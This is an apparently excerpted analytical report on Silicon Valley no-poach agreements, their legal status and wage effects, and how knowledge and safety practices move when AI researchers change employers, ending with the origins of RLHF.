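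That exchange comes from the *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlements*, a 2014 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a later lawsuit by employees. The ruling reviews the evidence the employees could have put before a jury, including how companies came to join the no-poach agreements. Adobe's chief executive at first wanted the ban to cover only senior managers. Jobs replied that Apple's recruiters would then be free to approach everyone else at Adobe, and Adobe agreed to a complete ban. Palm, a maker of handheld devices, refused a similar proposal. Its chief executive told Jobs that the idea was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal", and Jobs threatened Palm with a patent lawsuit.

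Others seem to have suspected the same thing. Schmidt preferred to share Google's list with competitors "verbally" to avoid leaving a paper trail that someone could use in a lawsuit. Intel's chief executive described a handshake deal with Schmidt and added, "I would not like this broadly known."

The companies sometimes restricted more than cold calls. In 2006 Google asked Jobs whether it could hire several engineers, three of whom had already left Apple, for a planned centre in Paris. Jobs objected, and Google dropped the centre. This weakens an early defence of the pacts in the Technology Policy Institute's *Antitrust and High-Tech*, which argued that they probably had little effect because the companies had never agreed to turn away people who wanted to move.

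The lists and complaints had an economic purpose. Each company would do best if it recruited secretly while the other kept its promise, so a pact lasts only if cheating doesn't pay. As an invented example, say a pact saves each company $10 million a year compared with open bidding, and a company that cheats gains $15 million a year until the other finds out and the pact ends. If δ is the value today of a dollar next year, and the other company finds out after one year, keeping the promise pays when

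10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15

which means that δ must be at least 0.33. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the right-hand side becomes 15 + 15δ, and δ must be at least 0.58. Companies that complain to each other quickly can therefore sustain a pact that would otherwise collapse.

AI companies would probably find it harder to keep to a no-poach agreement than Apple and Google did. A company that thinks the next year or two will determine who leads the industry puts little weight on later savings, and one exceptional researcher may be worth more to it than the money it would save from years of lower pay.

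### The settlement and the class action

The Justice Department's case, *U.S. v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al.*, ended without fines. The companies agreed that for five years they would not make or enforce any pact to limit competition for employees, whether or not it concerned cold calls. The final judgment is dated 17 March 2011, according to the department's case page.

In 2011, employees sued for lost pay. Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit settled for $20 million in 2013, before the judge, Lucy Koh, allowed the employees to sue as a group. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel offered $324.5 million in 2014, after Koh had allowed the group suit and the employees had won several other rulings. Koh rejected the offer. The first three companies accounted for 5% of the affected pay, so at the same rate the other four, with 95%, would owe $380 million.

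The four then raised their offer to $415 million. Koh approved it in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2015). The class had 64,466 members, all technical employees, so the average gross payment was:

$415,000,000 / 64,466 ≈ $6,440

The employees' lawyers asked for about $81 million of the $415 million settlement and got about $40 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge OKs $415M Settlement in Worker Suit Against Silicon Valley Giants* (2015). That left an average of about $5,800 per employee before smaller costs. The employees' expert had estimated their total loss at $3.07 billion, or about $47,500 each. The two settlements together came to 14% of that estimate, and to less than 5% of what the companies could have owed if they had lost at trial, because US antitrust law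 triples damages.

The companies disputed the expert's figure and never admitted guilt. They settled before Judge Koh decided whether to treat the agreements as automatically illegal, so the best-known no-poach case left the main legal question undecided.

### Why no-poach pacts lower pay

Many employees get a large raise only when another company makes them an offer, whether they accept it or use it to get a counter-offer. Losing even occasional offers can therefore reduce their pay substantially over time. In another invented example, an engineer has a 20% chance each year of an offer that raises their pay by 10%, so offers add an average of 2% a year. If a pact removes half of the offers, they add 1%, and after five years the engineer earns about 4.8% less than they would have without the pact.

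No-poach agreements can also hold down the pay of employees who would never have received an outside offer. People learn from recruiters' calls what they could earn elsewhere, and they share this with colleagues. Large companies also try to pay people in similar jobs similar amounts, so a raise for one engineer puts upward pressure on the pay of the whole group. Pixar's president testified that recruiting "messes up the pay structure". Facebook refused Google's proposal for a recruiting truce in 2008. In 2010, after losing many employees to Facebook, Google raised the base salary of all its salaried staff by 10% and gave each of them $1,000.

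Anthropic had a similar concern about fairness when it declined to match Meta's offers in 2025, but it made that decision alone, and its staff could still take the offers.

No-poach agreements can also lower pay at companies that never joined them. Gottfries and Jarosch (2026), in *No-Poach Agreements*, modelled a labour market in which workers raise their pay by moving to better-paying employers. In their model, if two of ten employers agree not to poach from each other, wages across the market fall by almost 5%, because the other eight face less competition too. No-poach agreements also reduce wages far more in the model than non-competes or wage-fixing agreements do.

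### Gibson's estimate of the effect on pay

*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) provides the best measurement of the pacts' effect. It found that they reduced salaries at the colluding companies by 5.6%, using data from Glassdoor, a website where employees report their pay. According to an earlier summary of the research, Gibson's *Policy Brief* (2021), the study compared full-time employees at eight companies (the seven in the lawsuits plus eBay) with employees in similar jobs at other companies in the same industries. Employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco submitted the most reports in the comparison group.

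The Justice Department's investigation forced the companies to end the pacts in 2009, and the timing was probably unrelated to trends in their pay. If the pacts were holding salaries down, the gap between the two groups should have closed afterwards. According to the 2021 version, salaries at the colluding companies were about 5% lower during the pacts but had caught up by 2012. Stock bonuses were about 40% lower during the pacts, although Gibson had much less data on them.

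The data start in 2007, two years after some of the pacts began, so Gibson could not check whether the two groups were paid alike before the collusion. The end of the pacts also may not explain all of the catching up. Google's 10% raise was a response to Facebook, which was free to recruit from Google throughout, so Google might have raised salaries in 2010 even if its pacts had continued.

Other problems would make the 5.6% estimate too low. If Gottfries and Jarosch are right about spillovers, the pacts also reduced pay at Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, and a comparison with those companies misses that part of the loss. If the practice was as common as Posner and Zheng think, the comparison group may also have included other colluders.

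To estimate the total loss, Gibson started from what the affected employees actually earned, about $52 billion over the period. If pay was a fraction d below its normal level, then:

loss = 52/(1 − d) − 52 billion dollars

At 5.6%, the loss is $3.08 billion, which matches the $3.1 billion in the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*. The institute, which funded the research, puts the average loss at about $28,000 per worker over five years. That average is based on 109,048 workers, a count Gibson took from the employees' expert. Using the 64,466 people in the final class, the average would be about $48,000. With either count, the companies paid back only a small part of what the pacts had saved them.

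Similar evidence comes from much lower-paid jobs. Many American chains once had clauses that barred branches from hiring each other's workers. Pay rose by 4% to 6.6% when the chains dropped these clauses under legal pressure, according to IZA's *Worker pay rose in U.S. chains that abandoned no-poaching clauses* (2023).

If a pact had the same effect on safety researchers, someone at the top of OpenAI's advertised range, $445,000, would lose about $25,000 a year in salary and could lose more in shares. The loss would be smaller if only two companies made the pact and several others kept bidding.

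### The effect on innovation

A company that expects to keep its engineers has more reason to invest in long projects, so a no-poach pact could conceivably help innovation. In the working paper *Anti-Poaching Agreements, Corporate Hiring, and Innovation*, Ferrés, Kankanhalli and Muthukrishnan (2022) found that the colluding companies were more innovative than comparable ones during the pacts and that their output fell when the pacts ended. Muthukrishnan writes in Tulane University's business school magazine that the companies invested more in research and produced better patents while they were confident they would keep key staff. Much of the financial gain went to senior executives.

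The study is weak support for the pacts. It covers a handful of companies, including Apple and Google when both were entering the smartphone business, and comparable companies for those two are hard to find. It also measures innovation at the companies that colluded, whose gain could have come at the expense of other companies that lost the chance to hire people with new ideas.

*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) used changes in many states' laws and reached a different result for non-competes. Easier enforcement led companies to spend more on research but reduced patenting, because inventors moved less. The study is better evidence on restricting mobility in general, though a non-compete also stops people from founding a rival company, which a no-poach pact does not.

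Economic theory doesn't settle the question either. In Shy and Stenbacka's model (*Anti‐Poaching Agreements in Labor Markets*, 2019), no-poach agreements always raise profits and hurt workers, but whether society loses overall depends on how costly it is to change jobs and how much more productive people become when they do. *Self-Enforced Job Matching* (2023) makes a more favourable case, showing that these agreements can stabilise a market where people care who their colleagues are or work much better in certain teams. Without an agreement, such a market may never settle, because some company can always gain by hiring a few people away. Alignment teams may well fit that description, but the agreement achieves stability by suppressing wages, and companies can also keep a team together by paying it more.

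### What the law forbids and allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But some agreements, such as price-fixing, are so reliably harmful that courts treat them as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by arguing that they had good reasons or did no damage. The Justice Department's position in 2010 was that "naked" no-poach agreements, which serve no wider joint project, are also illegal per se.

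The department's argument relied on cases about customers and suppliers. In one case, two billboard companies agreed that neither would bid for a site within a year of the other giving it up, and an appeals court upheld criminal convictions. The department argued that there was no reason to treat competition for employees differently.

An agreement escapes the per se rule if it is "ancillary", meaning that a genuine collaboration reasonably needs it. The Silicon Valley pacts failed this test even though some of the companies did work together, because they covered every employee, including people with no part in the joint work. For written collaboration agreements, the 2010 settlement set conditions on any promise not to recruit:

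- The contract must name the collaboration that the promise supports.
- It may cover only employees expected to be directly involved, and must identify them.
- It must end on a specific date or event.
- The companies must sign it.

These conditions have expired and bound only the companies that settled, but they remain a useful checklist. The settlement also allowed a company to adopt, on its own, a policy of not recruiting from another company, as long as it didn't ask or pressure anyone else to do the same.

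In 2016 the Justice Department announced that it would treat naked no-poach agreements as crimes. It had previously brought civil cases, and it continued to settle some that way. Oxera's *How do non-poaching agreements distort competition?* describes a 2018 civil settlement with the rail equipment makers Knorr-Bremse and Westinghouse Air Brake, which had allegedly agreed not to hire each other's workers without permission.

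The criminal cases have gone badly for the government. In April 2022 a jury in Colorado acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive, accused of agreeing with other healthcare companies not to solicit each other's staff. The judge had told jurors to convict only if the agreements were meant to end meaningful competition for those employees. A year later a judge in Connecticut acquitted six people from the aerospace industry before their case reached the jury. They had allegedly agreed to restrict hiring of engineers between a manufacturer and its suppliers, but the arrangement had so many exceptions that engineers kept moving between the companies.

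Prosecutors have had more success in cases that involved wages. A nurse-staffing company pleaded guilty in 2022 to a conspiracy covering both recruitment and pay, and in April 2025 a Nevada jury convicted a home-care executive of fixing nurses' wages.

The acquittals did not make no-poach agreements lawful. A criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while employees suing for lost pay need only show that their claim is more likely true than not. In January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued new guidelines on antitrust and workers, reaffirming that agreements not to recruit or hire can be crimes, even if unwritten.

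European law is also strict. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, in its first decision against a cartel in a labour market. Delivery Hero owned a minority stake in Glovo at the time. Their agreement began as a no-hire clause covering certain employees and grew into a general agreement not to poach each other's staff. The companies had also shared sensitive information and divided up national markets, so it is unclear how large the fine would have been for the no-poach agreement alone.

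### Four arrangements AI companies might try

An agreement between two companies not to recruit each other's safety staff is probably illegal in both the United States and the European Union. The companies might argue that losing key people mid-project makes the release of a dangerous model more likely, but under the per se rule an American court would not consider that argument. Limiting the agreement to a few dozen people would not help their case unless those people were working on something together. If the agreement had many exceptions, the companies might avoid a criminal conviction, as the aerospace defendants did, but their employees could still sue.

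Such a pact could also increase the companies' combined share of the field. A company that can't recruit from its main rivals has to recruit elsewhere. In the study by Ferrés and colleagues, the colluding companies advertised more jobs than comparable companies during the pacts. Suppose a pact had stopped Anthropic from hiring the 21 people on the METR recruiter's list who came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Anthropic had hired 21 people from nonprofits and universities instead. The three companies' share of the 2025 list would then be 17% rather than 14%.

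**Two companies agree to divide safety researchers between them.** One might hire specialists in interpretability while the other hires people who test for dangerous abilities. This is also probably illegal, and a prosecutor might find it easier to prove than a promise not to make cold calls. The companies would be dividing a market outright, as the billboard companies did. Each researcher would have one fewer serious potential employer, and specialists already have few.

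A company that decides on its own not to recruit from nonprofits is probably acting lawfully in the United States, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. A frontier company could stop approaching METR's staff, but it could not safely ask its rivals to do the same, and it should be careful about making promises to METR itself. The Justice Department treated the pact between Google and Intuit as illegal per se even though it bound only Google.

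A company could, however, include a limited no-poach promise in a contract for METR to test its models. The 2010 settlement allowed reasonably necessary restrictions in contracts with consultants and auditors. A clause that stopped the company from recruiting the evaluators while they were examining its models would probably qualify, especially as an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company may be reluctant to criticise it.

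**A joint safety project can probably limit hiring among its members lawfully if the restriction fits the project.** For example, three companies might each lend four researchers to a one-year project on detecting deception, and agree in writing not to recruit those 12 people from each other until it ends. Without that promise, a company might hold back its best people for fear of losing them. A court would probably apply the rule of reason because the agreement names the project, covers only the people involved and has an end date. If the companies extended the promise to all their safety staff, or let it continue after the project ended, their agreement would be close to the one between Apple and Google.

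Even a well-drafted clause could conflict with state law. California's ban on non-competes also restricts other contracts that keep people from working where they like, and the 2010 settlement left open whether the hiring restrictions it permitted would be legal in California.

### Safety talks and the lawsuit of 2026

The leading AI companies bid openly for each other's staff in 2025 and 2026, which makes a general no-poach pact among them unlikely. The bidding is weaker evidence about safety researchers, who were not the targets of the largest offers. The Silicon Valley companies that made no-poach pacts kept them secret for years, so an agreement covering a few dozen people could go unnoticed for a long time.

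In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Under US law, similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement. The complaint is about the pace of development, not hiring, but it may make companies' lawyers nervous about any meeting between rivals, including one to set up a joint safety project with shared staff.

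Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, later asked antitrust experts about the issue in November 2026. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance would probably be enough for cooperation over staff. The law already permits a joint project with a limited hiring clause, and companies mainly need to know how regulators would apply the conditions for such clauses to safety work. A waiver broad enough to cover recruitment would remove the protection that safety researchers now have against a no-poach agreement like Apple and Google's.

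Companies that discuss safety with each other would also be wise to avoid discussing pay. Adobe and Intuit had no pact with each other, but their human resources staff exchanged confidential figures on planned pay. Koh treated this as evidence of a wider conspiracy, because companies competing for the same people would not normally share such information.

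## What knowledge moves with a scientist

Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, but their new colleagues don't automatically learn it. The claim that these moves spread capabilities more than safety practice depends partly on how much the new colleagues learn and how much knowledge the old ones lose.

Codified knowledge is written down, for instance in a paper, a patent or code, and anyone with access to it can use it without hiring the author. Tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which training runs are about to go wrong, leaves with the person who has it. Some knowledge belongs to a team, because each member knows part of the work and whom to ask about the rest, so one person who leaves takes only a fraction of it.

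Most research on this subject concerns inventors, medical scientists and stock analysts. Two large studies published in 2026 follow AI researchers, though neither separates safety researchers from the rest.

### Tracing knowledge through citations

Patents cite earlier inventions, so they leave a rough record of who used whose ideas. Suppose an engineer patents a valve at one company and then joins another. If the second company's patents cite the valve patent more often after the engineer arrives, knowledge of the valve probably moved with the engineer.

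Counting citations after the move would exaggerate the effect, because companies tend to hire people whose work they already use. Comparing citations before and after has a different problem, since the company may be citing everything in that field more often. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, dealt with both problems by pairing each recruit's earlier patent with a similar patent by an inventor who had not changed employer. They then compared how the hiring company's citations to the two patents changed. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

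effect = (R_after − R_before) − (C_after − C_before)

R is the hiring company's yearly citations to the recruit's patent, and C is its yearly citations to the matched patent. The averages in the study work as a numerical example:

| Citations a year by the hiring company, per 1,000 patents | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 14.0 | 39.6 | +25.6 |
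| Matched patents | 5.1 | 6.1 | +1.0 |
| Difference | 8.9 | 33.5 | +24.6 |

Hiring the inventors seems to have added about 25 citations a year for every 1,000 patents. The recruits' patents were ahead by 33.5 citations after the move, but 8.9 of that lead existed before it.

The method assumes that, without the move, citations to both patents would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether citations to the two followed similar trends before the move. In this sample the trends differed slightly, because citations to the recruits' patents had started to rise in the two years before the move. Singh and Agrawal therefore built a smaller sample of 2,543 closer pairs, also matched on how often other inventors had cited each patent and on how long and how much its inventor had been patenting. In the smaller sample the early rise disappeared, and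 the estimated effect was still about 30 citations per 1,000 patents.

### How much the new colleagues learn

Singh and Agrawal identified 3,976 American patents with a single inventor who applied between 1981 and 1990 and later moved to another company. After adjusting for each patent's age, the calendar year and lasting differences between patents, they estimated that hiring an inventor raised the hiring company's use of that inventor's earlier patents by 202%. In the version published in 2011, the estimate was about 219%.

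Such large percentages partly reflect a low starting point. In the closer sample, hiring companies had made only 2.2 citations a year per 1,000 patents before the move, so almost the same absolute gain would be an increase of more than 1,300%. The absolute gain varies less between samples, at about 30 extra citations a year per 1,000 patents.

Only part of the increase is learning by hiring, in which a company's existing staff take up what the recruit knows, because recruits also cite their own earlier work. In Singh and Agrawal's closer sample, the recruits' own new patents accounted for 46% of the increase, people who had patented with the recruit for 22%, and everyone else at the company for 32%.

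Recruits' share of the company's citations to their earlier patents fell very slowly and was still more than a third eight years after they arrived, which suggests that colleagues were slow to pick up the ideas. A company that hires someone for what they know may therefore have to keep that person to go on using it, which gives the recruit a strong position in pay negotiations. This need to keep recruits also helps explain why AI companies offer stock that vests over several years.

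Even a well-managed company may see little sharing, because teaching colleagues takes time that an inventor could spend inventing, and most colleagues may have no use for the idea. The focus on patents with one inventor may make the recruits look more important than they usually are, because no co-inventor could have carried the idea to the new company or explained it there.

The study also does not fully establish that hiring caused the increase. A company's decision to enter a new field may lead it to hire an inventor and start using that inventor's patents at the same time. Singh and Agrawal prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas.

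Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied how AI hiring affected companies' output rather than their citations. They used more than 460 million job records to trace AI workers' moves among about 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023, and estimated how much a company's productivity depended on the AI investments of the companies it had hired from. The gains were two to three times as large as those from hiring other information technology workers, after adjusting for the size of the workforce.

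Companies made these gains when they hired from employers that had few layers of management and often ran quick experiments, but gained little from hiring elsewhere. Wang and colleagues think the first kind of employer produces generalists who know how to build a model and have seen how it behaves in use. By that reasoning, a researcher who has worked on one narrow stage of a frontier model would have less to pass on than someone who has followed a model from training to release. But the productivity gains include the recruits' own work, so these results can't show how much anyone else learned.

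### What the old colleagues lose

How much a scientist's departure harms colleagues is hard to measure, because scientists may leave when a project or department is already in trouble. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) avoids this problem by studying sudden deaths, whose timing is unrelated to how well colleagues' work is going.

One study identified 112 scientists, from a list of 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, who had died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. These stars had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools. The study matched 5,064 of the coauthors, each with a scientist who had a similar record and had worked with a star who was still alive. It then compared the two groups' papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

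After a star scientist's death, coauthors' output fell by about 8% and did not recover. Excluding papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, perhaps because coauthors were still working through the star's last ideas or spending grants they had already won.

Stars can help their coauthors with money and contacts as well as ideas, so Azoulay and colleagues compared coauthors who should have depended on the star in different ways. The loss was greatest, at an estimated 12.2%, among coauthors who worked on the topics most similar to the star's. Coauthors of the most cited stars also seem to have lost more, although that result is only borderline statistically significant. Former students, coauthors of the best-funded stars, and coauthors whose star had links to the panels that award government grants lost no more than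 others. Working at the same institution made no clear difference.

This pattern suggests that the coauthors lost a source of ideas. The star's published papers were still available, so any ideas they lost were ones the papers didn't contain. Colleagues lose less when a researcher moves to another employer, because they can still ask questions. If confidentiality terms stop the researcher from answering, the effect could be closer to that of a death.

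Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin later studied scientists who had never worked with the star. According to Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), these scientists published 8% more in the star's field after the death. Many were new to the field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. A dominant figure can apparently discourage outsiders as well as help collaborators. Alignment research is small enough for this to matter, since a few well-known people have strongly influenced which problems others work on.

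In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (2012), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Bhaven Sampat followed 9,483 elite life scientists and counted citations to work finished before a scientist changed institution. Scientists near the old institution kept citing the mover's articles almost as often as before, while those near the new one cited them much more. But patents from the old location cited the mover's work less, and the mover's patents in particular. Academics can apparently keep using a former neighbour's ideas through the literature, whereas companies that want to turn those ideas into products depend more on having the person nearby.

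Knowledge can also flow back to the employer that lost someone. In *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (2010), Rafael Corredoira and Lori Rosenkopf examined the patents of 154 semiconductor companies from 1980 to 1994. A company that lost an employee to another became more likely to cite the other's patents. The effect was stronger when the two companies were far apart, because neighbouring companies already had other ways to hear about each other's work.

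Former colleagues at different AI companies may stay in touch in the same way. Most leading American AI companies are in or around San Francisco, so by this evidence a move between them should create fewer new channels for sharing knowledge than a move between San Francisco and London.

### Whether a star's performance moves too

A star who changes employers may not do as well as the new employer expects, because part of their earlier success may have come from working at the old one. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda tested this with stock analysts in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008). Analysts suit this test because investors rank them by name in an annual poll, which measures their performance independently of their employer's opinion.

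Ranked analysts who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was steepest among those who moved alone and those who joined a bank with weaker research support. Analysts who moved between similar banks recovered after about two years. Analysts who took teammates with them or joined a stronger bank had no significant decline.

Teammates and support should matter in alignment research too, although an analyst's job is very different and the ranking depends partly on reputation. An interpretability researcher who relies on a colleague's software for inspecting models, and on engineers who can supply a model saved partway through training, will probably get less done at an employer that has neither. A researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a frontier company is like an analyst who joins a stronger bank, while one who moves the other way could end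 up producing much less.

A new employer also gains more than the recruit's own output. *Why Stars Matter* (2014), by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, examines what happened when university departments of evolutionary biology hired a star. The main benefit was that the department hired better people afterwards. Existing staff as a whole became no more productive, because gains among those who worked on related topics offset losses among those who didn't.

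If AI companies work the same way, a well-known safety researcher could concentrate talent by attracting people who want to work with them, even if they teach those people little. In the study, this effect was strongest at mid-ranked departments. A university or small nonprofit that could afford such a researcher might therefore gain more from the appointment than Anthropic would.

### AI researchers who move to industry

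Moves from universities to companies have changed what AI researchers produce. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publication records of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to confidential Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

Pay rose much faster in industry than in universities, but mostly at the top. The threshold for the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. These figures include shares received and options cashed in, but not options still held. They stop well before the bidding for researchers in 2025.

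To see what happened after a move, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with those who moved between universities. Both groups were willing to change jobs, which makes the comparison fairer than one with people who stayed. A move to industry counted only if the person had spent the previous four years in universities and then stayed in industry for four.

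Three years after such a move, researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have if they had followed the other group's path. They also obtained 530% more patents and earned 63% more.

The rise in patents makes up for little of the fall in papers because it starts from almost nothing. Before the move, these researchers averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Applying the percentage changes to those averages gives about 0.7 papers and 0.4 patents, a fall of about 1.4 papers a year and a rise of about a third of a patent. The patent estimate is also imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anything from a doubling to an 18-fold rise. The fall in papers is much more certain, at between 57% and 71%.

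A patent is codified knowledge too, because it describes the invention publicly. But its owner can stop others from using the invention, and companies don't patent everything they learn. Some of the missing papers are probably missing because the work went into products or was kept as trade secrets, and others may be missing because nobody did the work.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. It compared those who moved to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft with people who took tenure-track university jobs.

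| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved | University researchers who went to industry | Computer scientists who joined one of six large companies |
| Comparison group | Researchers who moved between universities | Researchers who took tenure-track posts |
| Time since the move | Three years | Five years |
| Change in papers | Down about 65% | Down 57% overall, 46% in AI and 65% in other areas |
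| Change in patents | Up 530% | Not measured |

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves reduce published research by about 1,050 AI papers a year, along with 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science. The numbers are rough because future company recruits' AI output had been growing much faster than the comparison group's before they moved. The estimate is too high if they were publishing more to attract job offers, since their output would have slowed anyway, and too low if they would have kept up that pace at a university.

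Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether publishing makes companies more likely to hire a researcher. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences, publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, the study compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar reviews and careers. For those not already at one of the six companies, acceptance raised the chance of working at one by about three percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points after three years.

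Together, these results describe a cycle in which companies use published work to find talented researchers, who publish less once hired. This tends to reduce what the public can read. The effect on students matters especially for alignment research, since many of its new researchers come from universities.

The papers that company researchers do publish are not necessarily worse. In the study by Miserocchi and colleagues, people who joined the six companies became more likely than the comparison group to produce an AI paper in the top tenth by citations, even though they became less likely to publish anything that others cited. But Jurowetzki and colleagues found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. The two results may be compatible, since an earlier version of the Jurowetzki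 study found that a move raised citations only temporarily, and researchers can produce more top-tenth papers while their average paper becomes less influential.

Neither of the 2026 studies fits the safety field well. Akcigit and colleagues count nearly every employer outside higher education as industry, so a researcher who left Berkeley for a nonprofit such as METR would be grouped with one who left for Google. Miserocchi and colleagues study six companies, which don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. The first study's data end in 2021 and the second's in 2023, before Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its rules on publication.

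Frontier companies may also be more willing to publish safety papers than other AI research, because safety papers give less away to competitors and can improve a company's reputation. If 20 university safety researchers who each wrote two papers a year moved to companies and followed the average in the Akcigit study, their output would fall from 40 papers a year to 14. If companies let them publish twice as much as other AI researchers, it would fall to 28. The evidence doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

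### What this implies for safety knowledge

Published safety methods can spread without researchers changing jobs. A move has more influence on what a researcher writes down afterward. If someone leaves a university for a company that restricts publication, what they learn there may stay tacit, or the company may record it only in internal documents.

Tacit knowledge moves with people, but the patent evidence suggests that most of it stays with the recruit and a few close collaborators. A company that hires an expert in testing for deception can expect better tests from that expert, but its other teams may not learn to design them, even after several years. To teach those teams, the company will probably have to put the expert on their projects and give the expert time to teach.

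Knowledge that a team holds is the hardest kind to transfer by hiring one person at a time. The stock analysts who brought colleagues with them kept their performance, which supports hiring a safety team together. Such deals are also worrying, because the old employer loses the knowledge its remaining staff would need to rebuild the team. The new employer benefits only while the team stays together, and acquired staff tend to leave sooner than ordinary recruits.

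None of these studies can measure the spread of safety procedures, because patents and citations don't record them. Suppose a researcher moves from one frontier company to another and persuades the new employer to test every major model for dangerous abilities before its staff can use it. That could matter more than any paper the researcher writes, but it would produce no patent and perhaps no publication, so a study based on citations would miss it. Such a study could also wrongly find that a practice had spread, since a company's researchers can cite a paper on safety testing while the company does no such tests.

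The same records miss much capabilities knowledge because companies keep it as trade secrets. Comparing citations to safety papers with citations to capabilities papers would therefore not show which kind of knowledge spreads more.

Procedures may still spread less easily than technical ideas, because a researcher can't carry out a company-wide safety procedure alone. Managers have to approve it, engineers have to follow it, and someone needs the authority to delay a release when a model fails. Inventors can reuse their old ideas without this help, and such reuse accounted for almost half of the increase in the patent study. Adopting a procedure requires people other than the recruit to change what they do, a kind of learning that Singh and Agrawal found to be limited. The obstacle would be smaller for a recruit who arrives senior enough to set the rules.

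This inference extends evidence from patents to a very different kind of knowledge, so it needs a direct test. Using the difference-in-differences method, researchers could record which tests and release rules a company used before and after it hired senior safety staff, and compare the changes with those at a similar company that hired none. Because there are so few frontier companies and so many of their procedures are confidential, the result would be closer to a set of case histories than to a study of thousands of patents.

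## What has spread when AI safety researchers changed employers

A few well-documented moves offer direct evidence on whether safety researchers take their employers' practices with them. A move plausibly spread a practice if it passes a three-part test:

- The practice existed at the old employer.
- It appeared at the new employer after the researcher arrived.
- The new employer had no simpler way to get it, such as a published paper, a law or pressure from customers.

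Suppose a researcher leaves a company that has outside experts test every model before release, and the next employer starts doing so six months later. That meets the first two conditions. But if the first company had published its testing method and a regulator had begun asking for such tests, the second company might have adopted them anyway. The researcher could still have helped it start sooner or test better, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish that.

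### Learning from human feedback

The best-known move by a group of safety researchers led to the founding of Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, partly because they feared that OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's founders had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour.

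RLHF began as alignment work. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from the problem that many goals are hard to write down as a score. A robot that cleans a table needs some measure of success, and if the measure is slightly wrong, the robot may maximise it without doing what anyone wanted. So the researchers had people watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices. If it gives two clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

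P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If the reward model gives two options rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose the first. Training adjusts the reward model to match people's actual choices, while the AI system learns by trial and error to earn the rewards that the reward model predicts. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about an hour of human feedback.

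OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described how OpenAI had used it to make GPT-3 follow written instructions. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described similar training at Anthropic. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders co-wrote the paper.

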